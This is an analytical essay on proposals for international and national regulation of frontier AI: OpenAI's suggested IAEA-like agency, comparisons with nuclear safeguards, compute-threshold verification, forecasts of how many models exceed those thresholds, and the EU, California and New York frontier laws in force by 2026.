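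Even so, the same duty would be harder for open models to meet. OpenAI's internal policy at the time allowed it to deploy a model with a "high" risk rating only if safeguards reduced the risk to "medium". A company can sometimes do this with filters and monitoring around an API. If it publishes the weights, users can run the model without those safeguards, so a model that qualified for release through an API might not qualify for open release. In 2024, OpenAI thought this mattered little because it did not consider even its most capable models especially risky.

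OpenAI has since become keener on open models. In testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, it said that it wanted "to open source very capable models". In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, from September 2026, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory federal rules for "the handful of well-resourced laboratories developing the most capable systems". He wanted the rules to spare startups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier, and he warned against turning safety rules into "open-weights policy by another name". He argued that most open models compete on cost, speed and control rather than at the frontier.

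Lehane's wording requires both a well-resourced developer and a highly capable model, so it leaves out a small developer that reaches the frontier cheaply. He also expected open models to keep getting closer to the September 2026 frontier. A law with a capability threshold fixed at that level would eventually cover their developers. If the threshold rose with the frontier, those developers would stay exempt, even with models as capable as the ones that had led him to call for mandatory rules.

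## The proposed international agency for superintelligence

In a blog post on May 22, 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed an international authority for superintelligence. It would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability or resources such as compute. It could inspect AI systems, require audits, test whether systems meet safety standards, and place restrictions on deployment and security.

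The power to restrict is the strongest of these, because inspections, audits and tests only produce information, which a developer could ignore. An authority that controlled "degrees of deployment" could let a company use a system internally, or offer it to a few thousand testers, but forbid a general release. Control over "levels of security" would let it require a company to protect a model's weights against foreign spies as well as ordinary criminals. OpenAI's proposal applied to "any effort" and made no exception for government laboratories or armed forces, though OpenAI may not have had them in mind.

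The agency would focus on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a catastrophe from which humanity could never recover. Individual countries would still decide what an AI may say. This would make the agency easier to join, because countries disagree about speech. Germany bans Holocaust denial, American law protects it, and China censors criticism of the Communist Party, so none of the three would accept a body that settled such questions for everyone. The two responsibilities would sometimes overlap, since the agency would have to concern itself with whether an AI may give out a recipe for a pandemic virus.

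OpenAI suggested that companies first voluntarily adopt some of the measures the agency might one day require, and that individual countries then put them into effect. The international authority would come last. The early stages could help the later ones, because companies would learn which tests work and national regulators would train people who could become inspectors. But a government that restricts its own developers before others do may fear falling behind, so each government has a reason to wait. OpenAI did not say what would persuade a country to go first, or when international rules should replace national ones.

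The post also explains why OpenAI would not simply stop. OpenAI believed that the benefits were enormous, that the cost of building superintelligence was falling every year, and that more groups were trying to build it. It thought that preventing superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. Falling costs and a growing number of developers would also make the agency's work harder, since it would have to find every project above its threshold. But its rules would be easier to enforce than a ban in one respect, because developers who can get permission have less reason to hide.

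### A joint project or a speed limit

Alongside the agency, OpenAI proposed two ways for the leading developers to coordinate their work, so that they could keep superintelligence safe and give society time to adapt.

Major governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would become part of. Developers inside it would no longer be racing one another, and inspectors would have fewer organizations to watch. But the project would put the most powerful technology in the world into one institution, so it would matter a great deal who controlled it. OpenAI did not say who would own the results or whether companies would have to join. Some efforts would remain outside the project, and the agency would still have to watch them.

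At the Senate hearing six days earlier, Gary Marcus had suggested a neutral international body like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. He wanted it to focus on AI safety, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. OpenAI's joint project would have both built superintelligence and studied how to make it safe.

The other option was an agreement to limit how much frontier capability could grow each year. This requires a scale of capability, such as the one Ho and colleagues later built. On that scale, GPT-5 is about one unit above GPT-4, which OpenAI released about two and a half years earlier. A limit of 0.2 units a year would have lengthened that interval to more than five years.

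A developer cannot choose exactly how capable a model will be. It might finish an expensive training run and find that the model's capabilities had grown by two years' worth of the allowed increase. The agreement would then need a rule on whether the company could use the model internally, where it might speed up work on the next one. The leading company would also have to wait at the limit while competitors caught up, and would want proof that they had stopped there too. These problems are probably why OpenAI wanted the agreement to have "the backing power of a new organization".

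### Senator Durbin's question and Senator Graham's

Altman had already raised the IAEA at the hearing, after Senator Durbin pointed out that an American agency would have no power over AI from abroad. Durbin asked Marcus how an international authority could regulate everyone fairly. Durbin set aside the examples of CERN and nuclear research because the government had been involved in that work "from day one", at least in the United States, while private companies were leading the development of AI. Marcus said the diplomacy was "over my pay grade", but he suggested that companies might support global rules because they would not want to train a separate, expensive model for each of 190 countries.

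Altman admitted that calling for a global body sounded naive, but said "there is precedent" and cited the IAEA. He thought the United States should act first and could then set standards that other countries would have to join. He said it could do this because of the chip supply chain, the limited number of competitive processors, and "the power the U.S. has over these companies".

The United States had power over the supply of AI chips. American companies designed the best ones, a Taiwanese company manufactured most of them, and a Dutch company made the machines that the most advanced factories needed. The US government had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. A country that depends on foreign chips might accept inspections to keep buying them. But the same pressure gives China a reason to make its own chips, and American influence would shrink if China succeeded.

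Senator Graham told Altman that a world organization would never "quite get this right" without doing something about China. Altman replied that it "doesn't necessarily have to be a world organization", as long as there was some standard or set of controls with global effect. A group of countries that controlled the supply of chips might be able to set such controls without China's agreement.

The blog post's requirement is harder to meet. OpenAI wrote that any effort above the threshold would need to come under the international authority, and that plainly includes a Chinese effort. A coalition without China could meet this requirement only by preventing Chinese developers from reaching the threshold. Altman never said whether he wanted China to be a member of the agency or a target of its controls.

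### How the IAEA works

The IAEA was founded in 1957, mainly to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy and to check that countries do not divert nuclear material and equipment under its supervision to military purposes. A country's duty to open all its nuclear sites comes mainly from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, rather than from IAEA membership alone. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and each signs a safeguards agreement that lets the IAEA check all its peaceful nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognizes their right to civilian nuclear technology.

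Under its safeguards agreement, a government declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and reports any changes. Inspectors visit the sites, count and weigh the material, take samples, put seals on containers and review camera footage. They then check the accounts for each site with a simple sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The amount of nuclear material measured at a facility rarely matches its records exactly, because measurements are imperfect and some material sticks to pipes and equipment. Inspectors therefore ask whether the gap is large enough to matter. For plutonium, the IAEA uses 8 kilograms as the approximate amount from which a country could make a bomb.

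This method can detect material missing from a declared stock, but not a secret factory. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had pursued nuclear weapons in places it had not declared. In 1997, the IAEA adopted a model for an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information, access to more places, and the right to look for traces of nuclear material in the environment. Countries can choose whether to sign it.

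If a country breaks its agreement, the IAEA's 35-country board can report it to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The board reported Iran in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions later that year. The board had reported North Korea in 1993, but North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

OpenAI wanted its authority to have stronger powers than the IAEA has.

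| Power in OpenAI's post | What the IAEA can do |
|---|---|
| Inspect systems | Inspect nuclear sites, as far as a country's agreement allows |
| Require audits | Require accounts of nuclear material and check them |
| Test compliance with safety standards | Publish standards, mostly advisory, and review reactors by invitation |
| Restrict deployment | No general power to close a reactor or limit its use |
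| Set security levels | Give guidance, while each government makes its own rules |

An agency closely modeled on the IAEA would check what governments declared about their AI projects and report violations. It could not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, which was the main purpose of the license Altman had described to the Senate.

### What an inspector could count

Nuclear inspections depend on tracking highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Every nuclear weapon needs one or the other, and both are difficult to make and possible for inspectors to detect and measure. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. A frontier training run needs thousands of them, few companies can make them, and each one can carry a serial number. Training data and algorithms are harder to track because anyone can copy them without the original going missing.

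An agency could keep a register of chips, track them from factory to data center, and send inspectors to count them. Electricity use would provide a second check, because a grid operator would notice the power drawn by a large training run. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months would take 25,000 H100 chips. Each chip uses up to 700 watts, so together they would draw up to 17.5 megawatts, roughly as much as 14,000 American homes, not counting cooling.

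But neither chips nor electricity show what a data center is doing, because the same machines can train a new model or answer customers' questions. For that, an inspector would need the equivalent of the nuclear accounts, with hours of chip use in place of kilograms. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and its records explain 95 percent of their time in a 30-day month:

100,000 chips × 720 hours × 5% = 3.6 million unexplained chip-hours

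At 40 percent of its top speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the gap amounts to about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Four months of such gaps would equal outside estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4. The accounts would have to be very accurate to rule out a secret training run inside a legitimate data center.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check whether developers follow rules on training large AI models. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory, and developers would keep records of how each training run produced its weights. Inspectors would check the snapshots against these records. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large stock of unmonitored chips. Regulators still relied on developers' own figures in 2026, so a working version of the plan remains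 some way off.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker (2023) concluded that, with the right preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those nuclear arms control had managed. Engineers would first have to find affordable ways to check hardware without exposing companies' secrets. Governments would also need to start an incomplete inspection system early, so that they could close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. This supports OpenAI's gradual route, provided that the early stages include real inspections, not only promises.

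The comparison with nuclear material is weakest on the amount needed, because the plutonium required for a bomb changes little from year to year, while better algorithms keep reducing the compute required for a given capability. If the plutonium requirement fell sixfold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for compute, the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms would drop to 37 grams in three years, and inspectors would have to search many more places for much smaller amounts.

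The theft of a model would also be hard to detect, because copying its weights leaves the original in place, whereas stealing plutonium reduces the stock that inspectors can weigh. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3's weights would take up about 350 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. An agency that counted chips might catch a large training run in progress, but it would have little chance of finding a finished model that had already been copied elsewhere. Security before and during training therefore matters more for AI than inspections afterward, and OpenAI was right to include it among the agency's powers.

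*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed an organization that would certify countries instead of inspecting individual companies or AI projects. The idea came partly from civil aviation, where a UN agency checks whether each government supervises its airlines properly. Countries could refuse to sell AI hardware to an uncertified country, or to buy goods made with its AI. These restrictions would give governments a reason to join, and they rely on the chip leverage that Altman had mentioned to Durbin. But a certificate shows only that a country has adequate rules and supervision, and an agency for superintelligence might have to deal with a single project that escaped them.

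### What OpenAI did not settle

OpenAI did not say which countries would belong to the agency, how they would vote, or what treaty would create it. The United States could join such a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators voting agreed to let foreign officials inspect some of the country's most valuable companies. A less formal arrangement would be quicker to set up but easier to leave.

OpenAI's own estimate also left little time to set up an agency, since it thought AI might overtake experts in most fields within ten years. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA opened less than four years later, but the treaty that made broad inspections a general duty only took effect in 1970. An AI agency that developed at the same pace would get its main inspection powers well after OpenAI's ten years had passed.

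The nuclear bargain would be hard to repeat for AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty places its heaviest duties on countries without nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep theirs, and accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI agency would need to focus its inspections on the countries furthest ahead, because they would have the projects it most needed to inspect. If it exempted their military work, as the nuclear system does, a government could avoid inspection by moving a frontier project into its defense ministry.

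The Security Council can impose sanctions on a country that the IAEA reports, but the same five nuclear powers can each veto them. Two of those powers, the United States and China, are the most likely places for a superintelligence project. In its post, OpenAI doesn't explain whose decision would stand if the American government wanted a company to deploy a system and the agency objected. Altman's appeal to US leverage doesn't resolve this, because nobody has comparable leverage over the United States.

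OpenAI called for "strong public oversight" and wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the limits and default behavior of AI systems, but acknowledged that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. Such a process might give the agency's rules more legitimacy, but it would not determine whether national governments had to obey them.

### Altman returns to the IAEA

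In 2025, Altman spoke more about the downsides of overregulation, including in his Senate testimony that May. OpenAI still warned about superintelligence, and in a November blog post it stressed that research on safety and alignment should inform global decisions, according to Rediff (2025).

Altman revived the comparison with the IAEA on February 19, 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. According to Outlook India's *Altman Calls For Global AI Regulator*, he said that OpenAI expected the world "may need something like an IAEA" to coordinate AI internationally, and that speed would be an especially important part of its work. "May need" is a little weaker than the 2023 wording, "likely to eventually need". Headlines such as AFP's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026) focused on the word "urgently", but the full remarks in Daily Sabah's *AI regulation 'urgently'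 needed, OpenAI's Altman says* show that he applied it to regulation and safeguards in general. He also argued for international control on a ground he had not raised with Durbin, warning that concentrating AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin".

The US government was moving away from the role that Altman had proposed for it in 2023. In a review of the summit, the think tank Brookings (2026) judged that the US might support voluntary cooperation, since it had endorsed the summit's declaration, but opposed formal structures for governing AI globally. An agency with power over American companies would be among the most formal of these structures.

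OpenAI made a more modest proposal on September 21 in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which it published after talks between the United States and China (Curi, 2026, *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks*). The company asked for common measurements, shared procedures for reporting incidents, and a mechanism to connect national and international standards for frontier AI. It still wanted the United States to lead.

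Two days later, Altman took this plan to the Security Council, which receives the IAEA's reports of violations. France had convened the meeting, the Council's first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, Altman wanted common standards to let countries compare evidence and verify compliance, and secure channels between governments and technical experts. He also said companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would remain under human control. This plan is more practical than the one from 2023 because countries could begin sharing measurements and incident reports without first agreeing on who might overrule them, but it is also weaker because standards need someone to enforce them.

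In private, Altman still seems to favor an agency. In October, The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that he had told employees at a meeting about three proposals for developing AI safely. Huxiu's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of that report, describes them as an international body like the IAEA, a merger of the main AI laboratories, and a single company so far ahead that it could stop everyone else. Altman leaned toward the international body and rejected the single company. The merger resembles the joint project OpenAI proposed in 2023, except that governments would have set up that project. The information came from two people who knew what was said at the meeting, so it is weaker evidence than a public statement. They also said Altman thought OpenAI could not risk falling behind while it waited for others to coordinate.

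Huxiu also reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body for frontier AI, to open around the end of 2026. The companies disagreed about whether it should test models itself or leave testing to others. The body would be a clear example of the first step in OpenAI's route, in which companies adopt measures voluntarily. Companies were still working on that step more than three years after the post.

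### The speed limit returns

OpenAI returned to the idea of limiting growth on November 30, 2026. In its *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

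The 2023 version would have limited how much capability grew in a year, whatever the state of safety research. Under the new version, developers could advance quickly if their safeguards kept up, but might have to stop for several years if they did not. This addresses the danger better, because approaching an uncontrollable system slowly is still dangerous. But it is harder to apply, since people would have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough as well as how capable the model was. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the new version left open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a company that ignored it. Under the 2023 version, a new international organization would have checked compliance.

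Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay the same day calling for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, Constantin wrote, "at a real competitive cost". These pauses show that companies can slow down on their own for a few weeks, but not that any company would accept a long delay while a competitor continued, the situation an agency would have to manage.

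### The UN's call and the Paris Call

UN Secretary-General António Guterres made his own proposal at an AI safety summit in Barbados on November 23, 2026, asking countries to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that could not otherwise apply the rules. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted countries to develop it within a year. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade them to do so.

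He spoke to the Security Council the next day and asked for common ways to evaluate and verify risks. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he said nuclear energy, aviation and medicine had earned trust because the world held their makers to account. His list of measures, like OpenAI's, includes testing and independent oversight, but it does not mention a power to restrict deployment. It also gives more attention to countries without frontier developers, which OpenAI barely considered in its post. At the Barbados summit, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said governments like hers should be able to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. That power would let a small country act without waiting for an international agency.

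Industry support is uneven. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Nvidia's opposition would matter to any agency that planned to track chips, because Nvidia makes so many of them.

France had gathered signatures for a separate declaration, the Paris Call. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, signed it on November 9, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They agreed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed.

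By the Barbados summit two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among the signatories. allAfrica reported that he wanted companies to accept the principles as a condition of market access. Trager and colleagues had suggested similar pressure in 2023. Such pressure could influence American and Chinese developers that sell abroad even if their governments did not take part, but it would not affect a project that a government kept for its own use.

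## Which developers a frontier-only line would have caught

The burden of OpenAI's proposal would have depended first on how many developers it covered. OpenAI never gave a numerical threshold, but there are three natural candidates for where to draw the line: training compute of 10²⁵ FLOP, which the European Union later adopted; 10²⁶ FLOP, the usual American figure; and capability greater than GPT-4's, which is roughly what OpenAI's relative test meant in June 2023.

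### The count in mid-2023

When Altman testified, GPT-4 was the only model known to have passed 10²⁵ FLOP. *Data on AI Models*, from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, lists GPT-4, from March 2023, as the first at that scale. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on the hardware and the length of the training run, and labels the figure low-precision. If the estimate were twice the true value, GPT-4 would be almost exactly at 10²⁵. The true value would have to be nearly five times the estimate to reach 10²⁶.

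Google's PaLM 2, released in May 2023, was probably the closest rival. Press reports at the time gave it 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens of training text, which implies about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the GPT-4 estimate. Anthropic published no figure for Claude 2, and Epoch AI does not list it among the models above the line. Meta's open-weight Llama 2, released that July, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the amount needed to reach the line.

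A line at 10²⁵ would therefore have caught only OpenAI, and a line at 10²⁶ would have caught nobody. No released model was clearly more capable than GPT-4. But OpenAI had suggested requiring a license to create a model, so training runs in progress would also have counted. Google announced in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, while Altman told Senator Hawley that OpenAI was not training GPT-5. Under OpenAI's test, Google might have needed the first license, for Gemini, while OpenAI kept selling GPT-4 without one.

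Two more developers reached 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of the year. Epoch AI estimates that Google used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Inflection, a startup less than two years old, reported about 10²⁵ for Inflection-2. Altman had named Anthropic and Microsoft as frontier laboratories, but neither had a model on the list by then. Anthropic's first was Claude 3 Opus, in March 2024. Epoch AI searched Microsoft's releases exhaustively and found none that qualified. A compute line would have caught a somewhat different group from the one Altman had in mind.

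The count also depends heavily on where the line is. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used Epoch AI's database to count notable models up to the end of 2023 and found four above 10²⁵ FLOP, 19 above 10²⁴ and 54 above 10²³. Lowering the line from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ would have given a licensing agency almost five times as many models to deal with in its first year.

### From one developer to twelve

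By about June 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models from 12 developers at or above 10²⁵ FLOP. The table lists each developer's first such model. All the figures are estimates except Inflection's, and some are rough. Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models whose actual compute it knew.

| Developer | First model on the list | Year | Compute (FLOP) | Basis of the figure | Open weights for any listed model |
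|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Hardware and training time | No |
| Inflection | Inflection-2 | 2023 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Company's own figure | No |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Benchmarks and hardware | No |
| Zhipu | GLM-4 | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and data | No |
| Mistral | Mistral Large | 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Training cost | Yes, Mistral Large 2 |
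| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Benchmarks | No |
| Aramco | Metabrain | 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and data | No |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B | 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and data | Yes |
| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and data | Yes |
| xAI | Grok-2 | 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | Hardware and training time | Yes, since August 2025 |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro | 2024 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and data | No |
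| Huawei | Pangu Ultra | 2025 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and data | No |

Nine of the twelve were not among the frontier laboratories that Altman had named to senators. Five of the nine were large companies that could afford lawyers: Meta, Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. The other four were younger firms: Inflection, Mistral, xAI and China's Zhipu. Mistral's founders set it up in April 2023, a month before the hearing, and Elon Musk announced xAI that July.

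xAI then became the first developer known to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, with Grok-3 in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates 4.6 × 10²⁶ for that model. If Congress had required a license at 10²⁶ in 2023, the first known model to need one would have come from a company that had not yet released any model when Altman made his proposal. OpenAI might not have needed one for some time. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5, from the same month as Grok-3, at 6.4 × 10²⁵, although it gives no figure for some other OpenAI models, including o3.

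Five of the twelve developers are based outside the United States, so an American license would have applied to them only if it also covered models sold in the United States. The incumbents OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still accounted for 19 of the 33 models on the list.

Four of the twelve developers have published weights for a model above the 10²⁵ FLOP line, but most open-weight models are much smaller. In 2024, Epoch AI found that almost half of the models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP had downloadable weights, and that most of those used less than 10²⁴. The line would therefore have exempted most open-weight developers, as OpenAI said it wanted.

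Some of those exempt models were very capable. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. It still did better than the original GPT-4 on many standard tests, so a line fixed at GPT-4's capability would have caught it, although a line at 10²⁵ FLOP would not have. OpenAI's relative test would probably also have exempted it, because the public had been using more capable models for months by then.

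### The forecast and what happened

In their April 2025 forecast, Kumar and Manning projected that the compute used for AI worldwide would grow about fourfold a year, and assumed that developers would divide it between large and small training runs much as they had from 2017 to 2023. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table shows their median number of models released by each date, with the range they thought 90 percent likely to contain the actual number.

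| Line | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |

The forecast for the lower line looked accurate early on, since Epoch AI's mid-2025 count of 33 was already within the predicted range for the end of that year.

The forecast for 10²⁶ looks too high, though the evidence is poor. Kumar and Manning counted two models above that threshold in April 2025. Epoch AI's list from a few months later also has two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic didn't release Claude Opus 4 until May, so the estimate for one of the original two must have dropped below the threshold. Epoch AI calls its figure of 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Claude Opus 4 speculative. Grok 4 followed in July 2025 at about 5 × 10²⁶, and Epoch AI still described it in 2026 as the largest known training run.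 Most leading developers no longer disclose their compute, so other runs may have been larger.

Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026 makes the outside estimates look even less reliable. Kaplan wrote that most of the year's models had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. One commenter on backslashN's post had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the Claude Opus 4 series and now thought that several of those models were below the line, but still expected Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to be above it. An outsider listing the developers covered by a rule at 10²⁶ could therefore easily be wrong about individual models, and perhaps about whole companies.

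Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, or 10 if investment stalled and 80 if it boomed. Among models with public compute estimates, the count now looks closer to the low scenario. This may be partly because developers found cheaper ways to improve their models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how disappointment with GPT-4.5 strengthened doubts inside AI companies about ever larger pretraining.

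Kumar and Manning also tried a line that moves with the frontier, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Their median estimate stayed at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, steady enough for a regulator to plan its staff around. This is the closest compute equivalent of a frontier-only rule, but like any rising line, it would free older models from the rules as larger ones appeared.

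### The lines that governments adopted

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first American rule to use a compute threshold. It required developers to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, including how they protected the model's weights and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. That would have covered some of the small biological models that OpenAI's written proposal missed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before xAI released Grok-3. The order may briefly have covered Grok-3, because the reporting duty applied during training, but no developer is known to have released a model above the main threshold while the order was in force.

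Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations of training compute counts as posing systemic risk unless the developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate models below that line. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act exempts open-weight developers from some paperwork unless their model poses systemic risk. This follows the principle in OpenAI's 2023 blog post that publishing the weights should not exempt a highly capable model.

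The number of models the Act covers can differ from the number above 10²⁵. Kumar and Manning point out that a model available only in China would fall outside the Act, and that video generators such as OpenAI's Sora might not count as general-purpose. But a company that substantially modifies someone else's model could become responsible for it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. A company becomes a "frontier developer" under the law when it starts training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to the National Law Review, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The most demanding duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous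 calendar year. The reporting requirement covers only frontier models, so Anthropic would not have to publish a report for a Claude model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, even if that model advanced the state of the art.

Legislators weakened the bill before it passed. An analysis by a California State Assembly committee shows that they removed a requirement, due to start in 2030, for the kind of independent audits Altman had asked the Senate for. They also removed the state attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology will recommend changes to the legislature every year, starting by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Altman had not said who would move the line. Under this law the legislature will, but slowly, because each change will need a new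 law. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps toward mandatory safety standards and oversight.

New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The final version copies California's 10²⁶ and $500 million thresholds and requires large developers to publish safety protocols. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendments also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements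 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that an existing regulator, the state's Department of Financial Services, will write the detailed rules and enforce them.

| Rule | Compute line | Revenue line | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ (10²³ for biological data) | None | Report training runs, security and test results to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
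| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents | In effect since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million for the heaviest duties | Transparency reports; safety framework for large developers | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | $500 million for the heaviest duties | Safety protocols for large developers | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

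Illinois has passed a frontier law too. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three state laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws may not last, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

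None of the four rules in the table requires a license, so a developer can train and release a model of any size without waiting for permission. The European Commission's power to make a developer withdraw a model comes closest to the revocation Altman described, but it applies only once the model is on the market. The one American rule that did use similar licenses was an export control, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. Companies would have needed a license to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule exempted open-weight models, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it.

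### What a revenue line does

A compute line applies regardless of who trained the model. Suppose a startup with $50 million in sales and a company with $50 billion each train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Under the EU's line, they have the same duties. In California, both must publish transparency reports, but only the larger company must publish a safety framework. The legislature added a revenue test to spare smaller companies that duty. According to a July 2025 analysis from the California State Assembly, a revenue line at $100 million would "avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Legislators later raised it to $500 million.

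Few startups can benefit from the revenue line, because a training run of that size is expensive. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million hours of H100 time at the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, or about $140 million at $2 an hour. A company with less than $500 million in sales can usually afford this only with money from investors. The revenue line therefore mainly helps well-funded startups that have not yet sold much, such as xAI in its first years. Universities and small firms don't benefit from it because the compute line already exempts them.

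New York's first version instead defined a large developer by its spending on compute, so a startup that spent its investors' money on huge training runs would have counted as large before it had any customers. Compute spending is a better guide than revenue to who can build a dangerous model. But revenue better reflects who can pay for compliance out of earnings, and it is easy to check because companies already keep accounts. California also counts affiliates' revenue, so a large company can't avoid the threshold by moving its training into a small subsidiary.

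The heaviest duties apply only to companies that exceed both the revenue and compute thresholds, so the revenue threshold can't make up for a compute threshold that is too high. If a developer became efficient enough to keep every model below 10²⁶ FLOP, neither state's law would cover it, however much it earned. The rules based on company size that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed would avoid this problem.

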